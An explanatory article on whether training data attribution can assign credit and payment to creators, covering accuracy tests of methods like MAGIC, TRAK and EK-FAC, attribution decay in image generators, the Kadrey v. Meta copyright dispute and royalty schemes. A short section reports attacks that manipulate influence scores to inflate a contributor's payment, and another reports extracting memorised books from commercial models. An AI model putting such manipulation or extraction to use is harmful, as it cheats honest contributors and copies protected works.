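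Averaging over training runs can also hide a document's effect. Suppose that the loss on a question is always 2 without the document, and that with it the loss is 1 in half of all runs and 3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, yet the document changes the result every time. To capture such effects, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. *f-INE* similarly defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it.

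### Tests on one example at a time

Deng and colleagues tested predictions for single examples by repeating a training run with one example left out of one step and everything otherwise identical. They compared the resulting change in loss with the change their formula for the AdamW training method had predicted. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

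| Model and data | Rank correlation, highest learning rate | Rank correlation, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The usual formula, which assumes plain gradient descent, did worse in every case. On Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, its correlations were between 0.16 and 0.33.

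These figures are well below MAGIC's 0.97 on a model twice the size, but the two tests differ in the estimation method as well as the number of examples removed. Deng and colleagues approximate the curvature at each step, whereas MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, so MAGIC might do better on single examples as well. Its scores in the table above come from removing groups of passages, the smallest of which had about 20.

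The errors in Deng and colleagues' formula build up over later steps, so they may become much larger in pretraining, which has far more steps than the short runs in these tests. The researchers also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining, and these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the real errors. A court or a payment scheme could at least use them to identify which scores to disregard.

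### Fact tracing

Fact tracing tests an attribution method without repeated retraining. When a model states a fact, researchers check whether the method ranks the documents containing that fact above the rest. *Bergson* offers such a test for models too large to retrain many times.

A document containing a fact may not be the reason the model states it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which influential documents supported an answer without stating it, for instance by making names or relationships more familiar. A method that correctly identified those documents would fail the test.

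Published benchmarks also rank the methods differently. BM25, the search-engine formula, does better than gradient methods on some and worse on others. The benchmarks differ in training data, questions and tasks all at once, so nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from the documents the researchers had written. The researchers varied how many documents stated each fact, how many facts there were, and whether the data included distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about something else.

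Their measure was recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear among a method's top 50.

| Method | Recall, one document per fact | Recall, 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 0.9 | Below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The number of facts had less effect. On a harder task, learning invented rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the questions shared distinctive words with the right documents, such as the names of the invented functions. A benchmark will therefore favour BM25 if it repeats each fact many times and uses unusual names. Gradient methods have a better chance when each fact appears in a single document.

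Training data collected from the web normally contains repetition, so the harder version of the test would often be the relevant one for a payment scheme. But part of the drop may be a correct result, since the leave-one-out effect of one document among 50 that teach the same fact may be close to zero. Recall measures whether a method finds the whole group, which is closer to the NESS test than to the but-for test.

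Yu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to scores being diluted across whole documents. Together, their new loss and their use of only the highest-scoring tokens raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

Someone still has to decide how many tokens to keep, and outside a benchmark there are no known answers to guide the choice. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using current methods for copyright or credit.

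### Removing the top-ranked data

Another test removes the documents that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour weakens. Yu and colleagues did this with an existing set of factual questions. When they removed the largest number of documents they tried, accuracy fell as follows:

| Method | Fall in accuracy, original loss | Fall in accuracy, new loss and top tokens |
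|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Simple gradient comparison | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% (new loss only) |

A larger fall means the method found more of the data the model depended on. Most of the improvement came from the new loss. Keeping only the top tokens changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction.

Removing any large amount of data may harm a model, so the result needs a comparison with random removal. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, made this comparison using language models with 67 million weights, trained from scratch on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they trained a model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, and compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

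Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern in all five models tested, by an extra 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that mattered for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found sentences that help with everything. It also found more useful sentences than BM25 did.

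This is good evidence about the 60,000 sentences as a group but weak evidence about any one of them, because the group could have done more damage than a random group even if only 10,000 of its sentences had mattered. Dai and colleagues do not treat the scores as predictions of what retraining without one sentence would show.

Matlin and colleagues describe a less successful case, in which researchers used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They trained the model on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead suppressed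 about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

A correct method can also fail the removal test. If 100 documents state a fact and the method correctly identifies ten of them, removing those ten leaves 90, and the model still outputs the fact.

### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods and found only moderate agreement within families of methods and little between families. They fine-tuned seven language models, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, on each of five tasks. For each of the 35 resulting models, they used the methods to score 1,000 random documents.

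One of their tests used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family, such as two that use gradients. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared shared words and the other compared meanings. A claimant using text similarity and a developer using gradients could therefore expect to disagree about more than a third of document pairs.

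Even related methods sometimes disagreed. Accuracy between two of the gradient methods was only 56% on general instructions, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other tasks. The gradient methods' rankings barely correlated with those of methods that compare meaning.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a claim and ignore negative results from others. A publisher whose articles closely resemble a chatbot's answers would prefer a text comparison, while the developer might cite a gradient method that gives the same articles low scores. Agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores would prevent this, but the agreed method could still be wrong. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the scores with retraining, so their study cannot show which family of methods is most accurate.

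### Manipulating the scores

Contributors may also change their data to get better scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) notes that paying more for influential data gives people a reason to inflate its influence. The paper shows that an attacker can alter the influence scores of chosen training examples, and can also manipulate scores that developers use to make a model fairer.

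*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) measured how much money an attacker might gain. In one set of tests, a contributor who supplied about 1% of the training data would have received between 0.5% and 1.1% of the payments with honest data. Manipulated data raised that share to between 2.3% and 7.5%, or roughly two to eight times the honest amount. The attacks worked even though the developer in these tests paid only for data that had influenced correct answers.

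When the total payment is fixed, every gain of this kind reduces what honest contributors receive. The accuracy tests described above might not reveal the problem, because they use data that nobody has tried to manipulate. The manipulated data may also have a real effect on the model, in which case even a perfectly accurate method would reward the attacker.

### From small models to large-scale pretraining

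Most of this evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

| What researchers tested | Largest model | Training covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's linear datamodeling score | About 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning |
| MAGIC's linear datamodeling score | About 10 million | From scratch |
| Predictions for one example at one step | About 1 billion | Fine-tuning |
| Tracing invented facts | 4 billion | Fine-tuning |
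| Agreement between methods | 8 billion | Fine-tuning |
| Removing top-ranked sentences | 67 million | From scratch |
| Removing top-ranked documents | 160 million | From scratch |
| Suppressing top-ranked tokens | 1 billion | From scratch |

A test on fine-tuning data doesn't show how well a method estimates the influence of documents used in pretraining. MAGIC's score of 0.97 on Gemma-2B is for the instructions that Ilyas and Engstrom added, not the web pages and books that Google used to build the model. Most authors and publishers who want payment are asking about pretraining data.

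The toxicity experiment comes closest to ordinary pretraining. The researchers used the model with 160 million weights to choose which tokens to suppress, and suppressing the same tokens also worked in models with up to a billion weights. But Matlin and colleagues point out that all these models trained on the same text, so it is unclear whether the finding would hold for models trained on other text. When a model is too expensive to retrain hundreds of times, researchers have to rely on substitutes such as fact tracing, which cannot establish what the model would have done without a particular document.

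## Does removing one contribution change what a large model produces?

A document may get an attribution score near zero because the method missed a real effect, or because the document had almost no effect. A better method would correct the score only in the first case. Distinguishing the two cases requires removing the document and checking whether the model behaves differently.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that a single training image matters less to any given output of an image generator as the training set grows. They call this attribution decay. They studied diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct pictures from copies with added random noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, often guided by a text prompt.

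### A model made of removable parts

Dai and Gifford's largest training set had 162,770 images, too many to test each one by retraining, so they built "diffusion ensembles", groups of diffusion models trained separately on different parts of the data. An ensemble generates an image by averaging its components' predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every component trained on it, which leaves only components that cannot contain any trace of the image.

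Removing one image must not remove any other image completely. Dai and Gifford ensure this by assigning each image to a different combination of components, with the same number of components in each combination. For example, four components are enough for six images:

| Image | Components that train on it | Components left after removing image A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | None |
| B | 1 and 3 | 3 |
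| C | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten components out of 20, so 20 components would in principle be enough to give each of the 162,770 images a different combination.

This removes A completely, but it also removes half of the components that trained on B, C, D and E. The change in the output therefore probably overstates the effect of A alone, so a finding of little or no change is more convincing.

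### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford kept the prompt and the random noise the same and generated the picture again without one unit of training data. They repeated this for every unit. If *y* is the original picture and *y*ᵢ is the version made without unit *i*, then

counterfactual radius = the largest distance between *y* and any *y*ᵢ

A small radius means that no single removal changes the picture much. The researchers measured distance mainly by comparing pixels and by using OpenCLIP, a neural network, to compare content.

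They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, and measured the radius for 25 to 100 generated pictures from each. The average radius fell roughly according to a power law:

average radius ≈ *a* × (number of training images)^(−*b*)

Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the training set explained 85% of the variation between ensembles for pixels and 59% for content (R² values of 0.85 and 0.59). The weaker fit for content means that other influences, such as the kind of picture, could account for a good deal of the variation.

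Dai and Gifford also tested several other explanations for the decline:

| Possible objection | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off components may differ from retraining | 1,282 ordinary models trained from scratch | 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits |
| Models that follow text prompts may behave differently | Ensembles that take text prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger training set | Data divided into 96 units at every size | 256 to 8,192 handwritten digits |
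| Models saw each image more often when the training set was small | Equal number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |

The radius fell significantly in every test. Of the 1,282 ordinary models, two were trained on all the images, and each of the other 1,280 was trained with a different image left out.

The test with 96 units is especially relevant to large contributors because each removal took out about 1% of the data, whatever the size of the training set. Even a contributor whose share stays at 1% may therefore matter less as the training set grows. But these units were random groups of data. A publisher's archive has its own subjects and style, so it may be harder to replace than a random 1% of handwritten digits.

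In six of the 24 ensembles, each unit consisted of all the pictures of one person, and in two it consisted of all the works by one artist. In both cases the radius was smaller with more data, although the artist result compares only two training sets.

Even a small radius means that the picture changed slightly. To look for pictures that no removal changed at all, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on handwritten digits made of only black or white pixels. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed, so completely unattributable outputs exist, but they made up only 0.4% of the sample. The claim that outputs are "often" unattributable relies on treating very similar pictures as the same, and a court might disagree about how similar they must be.

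### False attributions by similarity

Artists often look for the training image that most resembles a generated picture. Dai and Gifford tested this approach by removing the closest match and generating the picture again. If the new picture still most resembled the removed image, that image was not necessary for the resemblance.

Removing anything can change a picture slightly, so they compared the result with the removal of a random unit:

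false attribution rate = share of matches that survive removing the matched unit / share that survive removing a random unit

For example, if 60% of matches survive the first kind of removal and 80% survive the second, the estimated false attribution rate is 75%.

The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of ensembles trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one of the paper's examples, a picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work changed the picture significantly. In another example, a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged.

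### From 162,770 images to a billion

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for current image generators. For commercial models, this conclusion is an extrapolation. The experiments covered a 636-fold range of training set sizes, but some commercial models train on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest set tested. The trend may well continue at that scale.

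The special architecture is another reason for caution. An ordinary model may store an unusual image that an ensemble would blur, because the ensemble averages over many components that never saw the image. The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of ordinary models by a standard measure, but that does not show that both store rare images equally well. The check with ordinary models used at most 1,024 handwritten digits.

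Removing an artist's files may also leave many copies of their work in the data. Yavuz (2026), in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, gives the example of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. A model trained without any of Hockney's paintings might still produce something like it, because the data could contain parodies and other pictures that include it.

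The experiments show what happens if a file is missing from the training set, not what would have happened if the artist had never made the work. If Hockney had never painted *A Bigger Splash*, parodies of it would not exist either. An artist who wants payment could reasonably argue that influence through copies should count.

Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of repetition causes attribution decay. If so, removing duplicates from training data might make outputs easier to attribute. They also expect decay in other kinds of model, because repetition is a property of the data. But they did not test language models, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes decay in those models as an open question.

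### When every removal changes nothing

In the MIT article, Dai argues that if removing any one piece of data leaves an output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any single piece. This argument applies the but-for test, which has the same weakness here as in *Kingston*, the case of the two fires.

Suppose a training set contains the 100 documents from the earlier example, which all state the same fact, and 100 unrelated recipes. Removing one document from either group changes nothing. Removing 91 of the documents that state the fact makes the model lose the fact, while removing 91 recipes does not. Removing a group of documents can therefore distinguish redundant sources from irrelevant ones, but removing a single document cannot.

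Dai accepts part of this objection. When Yavuz asked whether the findings would protect companies from copyright claims, Dai replied that the matter was "trickier than that", and that if every artist joined a class action and companies had to remove all their work, the model would not exist.

Every artist could therefore pass the NESS test despite attribution decay, but attribution decay does not prove that any of them does. Diffusion ensembles are poorly suited to finding the sufficient sets the test requires. For example, removing A and F together from the table of six images would switch off all four components and leave no model. Researchers can test a group only if they treat it as one unit before training, as Dai and Gifford did with each artist's work.

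The paper leaves open the possibility of attribution to larger groups of examples. Dai and Gifford point out that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data, so a method can pass those tests even if no single example matters. This is consistent with the language-model experiment described earlier, in which removing 60,000 influential sentences made a model worse at handling a grammatical pattern.

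### Access and copying

Copyright owners often have to prove "access", which ordinarily means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work. A developer who downloaded a picture and trained a model on it had access to it, even if removing the picture later would not change what the model produces. This conflicts with Dai and Gifford's suggestion that unattributability appears to refute access.

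The removal test is more relevant to whether the similarity came from copying. Dai and Gifford cite an article on clean-room procedures, in which engineers write a program without seeing the program they want to replace. Training a model without a disputed picture is a little like such a procedure. If the model produces the same output, the similarity could have arisen without that picture. But the developer's actual model was trained on the picture, so the similarity may still have come from copying.

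James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious in the MIT article. Courts could use reliable attribution to determine whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but he thinks the paper gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter. Courts and technologists would then need other ways to assess copying.

Dai and Gifford also describe how a developer could produce outputs that pass the removal test, by generating pictures until one has a small enough radius and releasing only that one. Gifford thinks companies that want to claim their outputs are not derivative should adopt such methods. However, the guarantee would depend on how the developer grouped the training data, since one artist might have 500 similar pictures in it.

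Yavuz notes that even a successful defence of an output would not settle whether the developer could lawfully copy the works for training. A rule based only on single removals would also reward developers for copying more works. Dai himself calls it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

### A but-for test for infringement

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes making the but-for test part of copyright. Under its definition, an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. That definition could cover imitations of style that current law usually allows because they do not copy protected expression.

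They represent each work as a point in a space of possible works and study which points a system can generate from the works it has. In one of their examples, the system can generate anything that lies between existing works. If the works lie at 0, 1, 4 and 9 on a line, it can generate anything from 0 to 9. Without the work at 9, it could reach only 4, so every output above 4 infringes that work. Without the work at 0, it could not generate anything below 1, so every output below 1 infringes that work. Outputs from 1 to 4 infringe no work, because the system could still generate them if any single work were removed.

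| Works in the training data | Outputs the system can generate | Outputs that infringe nobody | Share that infringes nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 4 | 33% |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 and an imitation at 6 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 6 | 56% |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 and a new work at 100 | 0 to 100 | 1 to 9 | 8% |

The imitation at 6 originally infringes the work at 9. Once someone adds it to the training data, the system can reach 6 without the work at 9, so further outputs from 4 to 6 do not infringe. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing output to the data always enlarges the set of permitted outputs. Their result formalizes the problem with parodies of *A Bigger Splash*. A developer could therefore weaken an author's claim by training on imitations.

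The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the share of outputs that infringe nobody approaches 100% as the number of works grows without limit. This is because almost every output could still be generated if any single work were removed. The theorem assumes that new works are independent random draws from a distribution with "light tails", in which extreme works are very rare and no direction in the space is neglected. It also assumes that the system can generate anything between two outputs it can already generate, and that slightly shrinking the set of works only slightly shrinks the range of possible outputs.

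With "heavy tails", a work far beyond all the others, like the one at 100 in the table, can still appear however many works already exist. Liang and Lu show that the share then need not approach 100%. They suggest that literary fiction and avant-garde art may be closer to this case, while genre fiction and commercial films may have lighter tails. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how far apart novels lie in such a space.

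Groups of authors have stronger claims than their members do separately. In the example with works at 0, 1, 4 and 9, the owner of the work at 4 has no claim alone, and the owner of the work at 9 can object only to outputs above 4. If the test removes both works, the system cannot generate anything above 1. Liang and Lu conjecture that groups of limited size will still lose their claims as the number of works grows. It is an open question what happens if the groups grow too.

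Liang and Lu ask whether the system could produce the picture at all without an author's work, whereas Dai and Gifford ask whether the model would still produce it from the same prompt and random noise. An author may pass Dai and Gifford's test but fail Liang and Lu's, because a different prompt might lead the system to the same picture without the author's work.

A but-for test would also allow some exact copies. In the example, the system can generate the point at 4 without the work that occupies it, so under the test even an identical output does not infringe that work. Liang and Lu therefore propose their test as an addition to existing copyright law, which already covers outputs that are substantially similar to a protected work.

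### Memorised books and images

Large models sometimes reproduce particular works. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that such a model is itself a copy of the work under copyright law, whether or not any user ever obtains the text. They use "extraction" for when a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy.

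*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting book text from four commercial models. The researchers recovered two entire copyrighted books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Most attempts recovered at least part of a book's first chapter, but the output often diverged from the book after that. The researchers usually made only one attempt per book, so the results are a lower bound on what the models had memorised and are not a ranking of the models.

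Memorisation varies widely between books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* with Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. On one measure, the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* was 1.21% for the model with 7 billion weights, 2.46% for 13 billion and 20.91% for 70 billion. The models had barely memorised *Orlando*, although the largest had memorised more of it than the other two.

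Searching only for exact copies underestimates copying. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five small edits was 86%.

Image generators also reproduce training images, but rarely. Dai and Gifford cite research in which models trained on about a billion images produced nearly identical copies at a rate of around one in a million. At that rate, a service that generated 10 million images a day would produce about ten copies daily.

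A model may still be able to reproduce a memorised text after one file containing it is removed from the training data. A famous novel, for example, may appear in the data as several complete copies and thousands of quotations, and the model may have memorised it from all of them together. To test the novel's effect, researchers would have to remove every copy and quotation they could find.

Rare facts, like those in the specialist's manual described earlier, are more likely to depend on a single source. A model that can state them probably learned them from that source. This fits Dai and Gifford's explanation of attribution decay, because they expect outputs to become attributable again when data on a subject are sparse. But a model may also fail to learn a fact it saw only once, and then removing the document changes nothing. Like the only source of a rare fact, a few poisoned documents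 can matter if the model can't learn the same behaviour from the rest of the data.

### The effect of one book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta after it used books from unauthorised online libraries to train its Llama language models. Meta argued that there was no market for licensing their books as training data, partly because each book was worth so little to the model.

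Futurism's *Book Worms*, which draws on a Vanity Fair article, quotes Meta's expert evidence that one book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". If the figure is in percentage points, the change amounts to less than one question on a 1,000-question test.

Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls any individual book's contribution to performance "infinitesimally small and negligible", citing a declaration by Ungar, one of Meta's experts. That passage gives no percentage, so the 0.06% figure rests on press reports.

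Retraining noise can easily hide the effect of a single book, so a result that looks like noise does not show that the effect was zero. It also does not limit the effect of books as a group. If individual effects simply added up, a limit of 0.06% per book would allow a total of 100% after about 1,667 books, and the authors alleged that Meta had copied tens of millions of works.

Benchmarks may also measure the wrong behaviour. Removing a novel might have no visible effect on a test of mathematics or general knowledge but make the model worse at imitating the novel's author. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) alleges that Meta prepared training data to reproduce the style of Junot Díaz, one of the plaintiffs. It also cites the linguist Emily Bender, an expert for the plaintiffs, who said that a model can produce text resembling literary fiction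 only if its training data contain enough examples. Her point is about fiction as a whole, so it is compatible with Meta's claim that no single book matters.

The two sides also disagreed about memorisation. Meta wrote that none of the original expression from any individual work remained in the model. The authors quoted testimony from Ungar that, under conditions designed to make reconstruction as easy as possible, someone could with some probability recover one passage of about 50 tokens per book on average. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. The Llama 2 results for *The Great Gatsby* also count against the statement as a general claim about Meta's models, although they do not show that Llama memorised these authors' books.

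In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Meta's motion for partial summary judgment and denied the plaintiff authors' motion (*Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*). The plaintiffs had argued that a market could exist despite the low value of one book, because publishers could license many books together.

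## Can attribution scores decide what each contributor is paid?

Publishers who license many books together have to divide the money among the authors. An equal split does not reflect how useful each book was, and a split by word count is easy to game because authors can inflate their word counts. Paying each author according to their book's measured effect on the model would avoid both problems if the measurements were accurate enough.

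Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's a Credit Worth?* that the flat fees AI companies now pay for music do not reflect that some catalogues contribute more than others to a given song, and do not grow when the generated songs earn more. Royalties tied to contribution would also give musicians a reason to keep supplying useful work.

### The Shapley royalty share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, turned this idea into a royalty scheme. They ask how likely a model trained on only some owners' data would be to produce the output that a customer paid for. If *S* is a group of copyright owners and *x* is the output, the group's value is

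*v*(*S*) = log [*p*_S(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

Here *p*_S(*x*) is the probability that a model trained with the group's data produces *x*, and *p*₀(*x*) is the probability for a model trained without any of the owners' data. The scheme calculates each owner's Shapley value from these group values, replaces negative values with zero and divides the money in proportion to the rest. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the Shapley values were −0.58, 0.92 and 4.67, so the owner of 2 would receive nothing, the owner of 4 would receive 16% of the money and the owner of 9 would receive 84%.

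Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on groups of owners small enough that they could train on many combinations of the data. One group was four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt), and another was four brands with well-known logos. The painter whose style an image imitated received the largest share. In a test with five collections of text, abstracts of medical papers had the highest value for producing another medical abstract, while proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

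When Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands, the shares came out nearly equal. They regard this as the right result because it favours no brand. But splitting the whole payment by these shares still gives each brand about a quarter of the money for a logo it had little to do with, because dividing each score by the total removes any sign of how small the total was.

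The scheme must also set the developer's share. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as one more participant, without whom the data are worth nothing. The developer's share then grows, and the owners' share shrinks, as more documents repeat the same fact. In the earlier example, 100 documents contain a fact and any ten are enough for the model to state it. If the participants are added in random order, the developer completes the combination whenever at least ten documents come first, which has a 91 in 101 chance. The developer would keep about 90% of the fact's value and leave 10% for the documents' owners. If only ten documents contained the fact, the developer would keep about 9%.

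Owners can also increase their share by registering duplicates. Suppose two owners hold the same picture and one copy is enough to produce the output. Each receives half the payment. If one of them registers a second copy under another name, the payment is split equally among three entries, and that owner collects two-thirds. Wang and colleagues leave this problem open and assume that owners are honest.

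They expect the scheme to work best with a few large owners, since a small owner's share would be tiny and noisy. For a service with millions of sales a day, they propose calculating shares for a random sample of sales and applying the average shares to the day's revenue. This works if an owner's share is unrelated to the price of the output, but it would underpay a composer whose music mostly influences the expensive tracks.

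*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond training data to credit the base model, the work of fine-tuning it and the user's prompt. The researchers value each combination of contributors by how closely the images it produces resemble the final picture. Even unrelated images resemble each other a little on their scale, so weak contributors gained credit they had not earned. To prevent this, the researchers cut such contributors' credit in small groups to about 1% of its normal weight. They chose that setting by comparing results with human judgments, so the resulting shares depend on this choice as well as on the Shapley formula.

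### When contributors can leave

A payment rule also affects who agrees to take part. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that divides a fixed budget among the contributors who join. Each contributor joins only if the payment exceeds a private cost. They proved that Shapley payments can leave no stable set of participants, meaning that somebody would always do better by joining or leaving.

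A simpler rule always has a stable outcome, provided that each contributor's cost is below the budget and contributors add less value as more of them join:

payment = budget × (value lost if this contributor leaves) / (total value)

This rule pays each contributor for its leave-one-out effect. If two contributors with identical archives both join, neither receives anything. If one leaves, the other receives the whole budget, and the first has no reason to return. That suits a platform that needs only one of the archives, but it would be a poor way to pay two publishers whose identical archives a developer has already used.

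### Amounts, signs and stability

Wang and colleagues could retrain on combinations of data because they had so few owners. With many owners, a platform would have to estimate the effects, and a correct ranking is not enough for payment. Suppose three musicians share $1,000:

| Musician | True effect | Payment by true effect | Estimated effect | Payment by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $600 | 40 | $400 |
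| B | 3 | $300 | 35 | $350 |
| C | 1 | $100 | 25 | $250 |

The estimates rank the musicians in the correct order, but A is paid a third less than the correct amount and C is paid two and a half times the correct amount. Estimates of 600, 300 and 100 would divide the $1,000 correctly, but a platform that had promised a fixed sum per unit of effect would pay 100 times what it owed if it used them.

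An error in a score's sign can also change who is paid. If a musician helped to produce a song but receives a negative score, a scheme that rounds negative scores up to zero pays that musician nothing and gives the money to the others. The scores must also be reasonably stable, because few musicians can plan around an income that changes whenever the platform repeats its calculation.

### Leaving out 22 music catalogues

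Zhang and colleagues tested whether current methods meet these requirements. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates sound, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained it again 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time.

The full model generated 200 pieces of music. For each piece, the researchers measured how much higher the loss was for the model trained without a given catalogue. They treated this increase as the catalogue's true effect and compared it with the estimates of two attribution methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK (a version of TRAK for diffusion models).

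| | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the true effects | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation with the true effects | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Typical change in score per unit of true effect | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

D-TRAK and EK-FAC ranked the artists about equally badly, but EK-FAC's scores were roughly 1,500 times as large. A platform that switched from D-TRAK to EK-FAC at the same price per point would pay that many times as much for the same music.

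No single conversion factor could correct this for every artist, because for six of them EK-FAC tended to give higher scores on the pieces their catalogues had influenced less. If pay were based on these scores, those artists would tend to earn more for the pieces they had contributed less to.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of a catalogue's true effect from piece to piece, divided by the variance of the errors that remain after rescaling its scores. Zhang and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the threshold for royalties. The typical artist had a ratio of about 0.05, so the variance of the errors was about 20 times that of the true effect. Only a classical musician with 31 tracks passed the threshold, and only with D-TRAK. EK-FAC's scores for the same catalogue had the wrong sign, so whether this musician should receive royalties depended on which method the platform chose.

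The benchmark also has weaknesses. The researchers trained only one model without each catalogue, so retraining noise could account for part of the mismatch. They also measured every loss on music that the full model had generated. Loss was higher after removal in 97.6% of cases, and they took this as confirmation that removing a catalogue reliably has an effect. But a model usually fits its own output especially well, so a second model trained on all 22 catalogues might also have had a higher loss. Training that second model would show how much of the increase came from the missing music.

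A second test gave a similar result for written music. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of melodies and chords on the work of 100 artists, left out one artist at a time and generated 500 pieces with each model. They tested TRAK and LoGra, another gradient method. No artist passed the threshold with either method, and typical signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of the level needed to set royalties. LoGra clearly outperformed TRAK, and their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 10 trillion.

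### A royalty rule for noisy scores

Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of a creator's pay should depend on such scores. In their model, a platform pays

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attribution score × revenue

The score times the revenue is the part of the platform's income that it credits to the creator. Creators dislike uncertain income, and a number called risk aversion measures how strongly. The royalty rate is

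royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

limited to between 0 and 100%. Informativeness is the average change in the true effect when the score rises by one unit. If the errors are random and the scores have the right scale, it equals SNR / (1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio.

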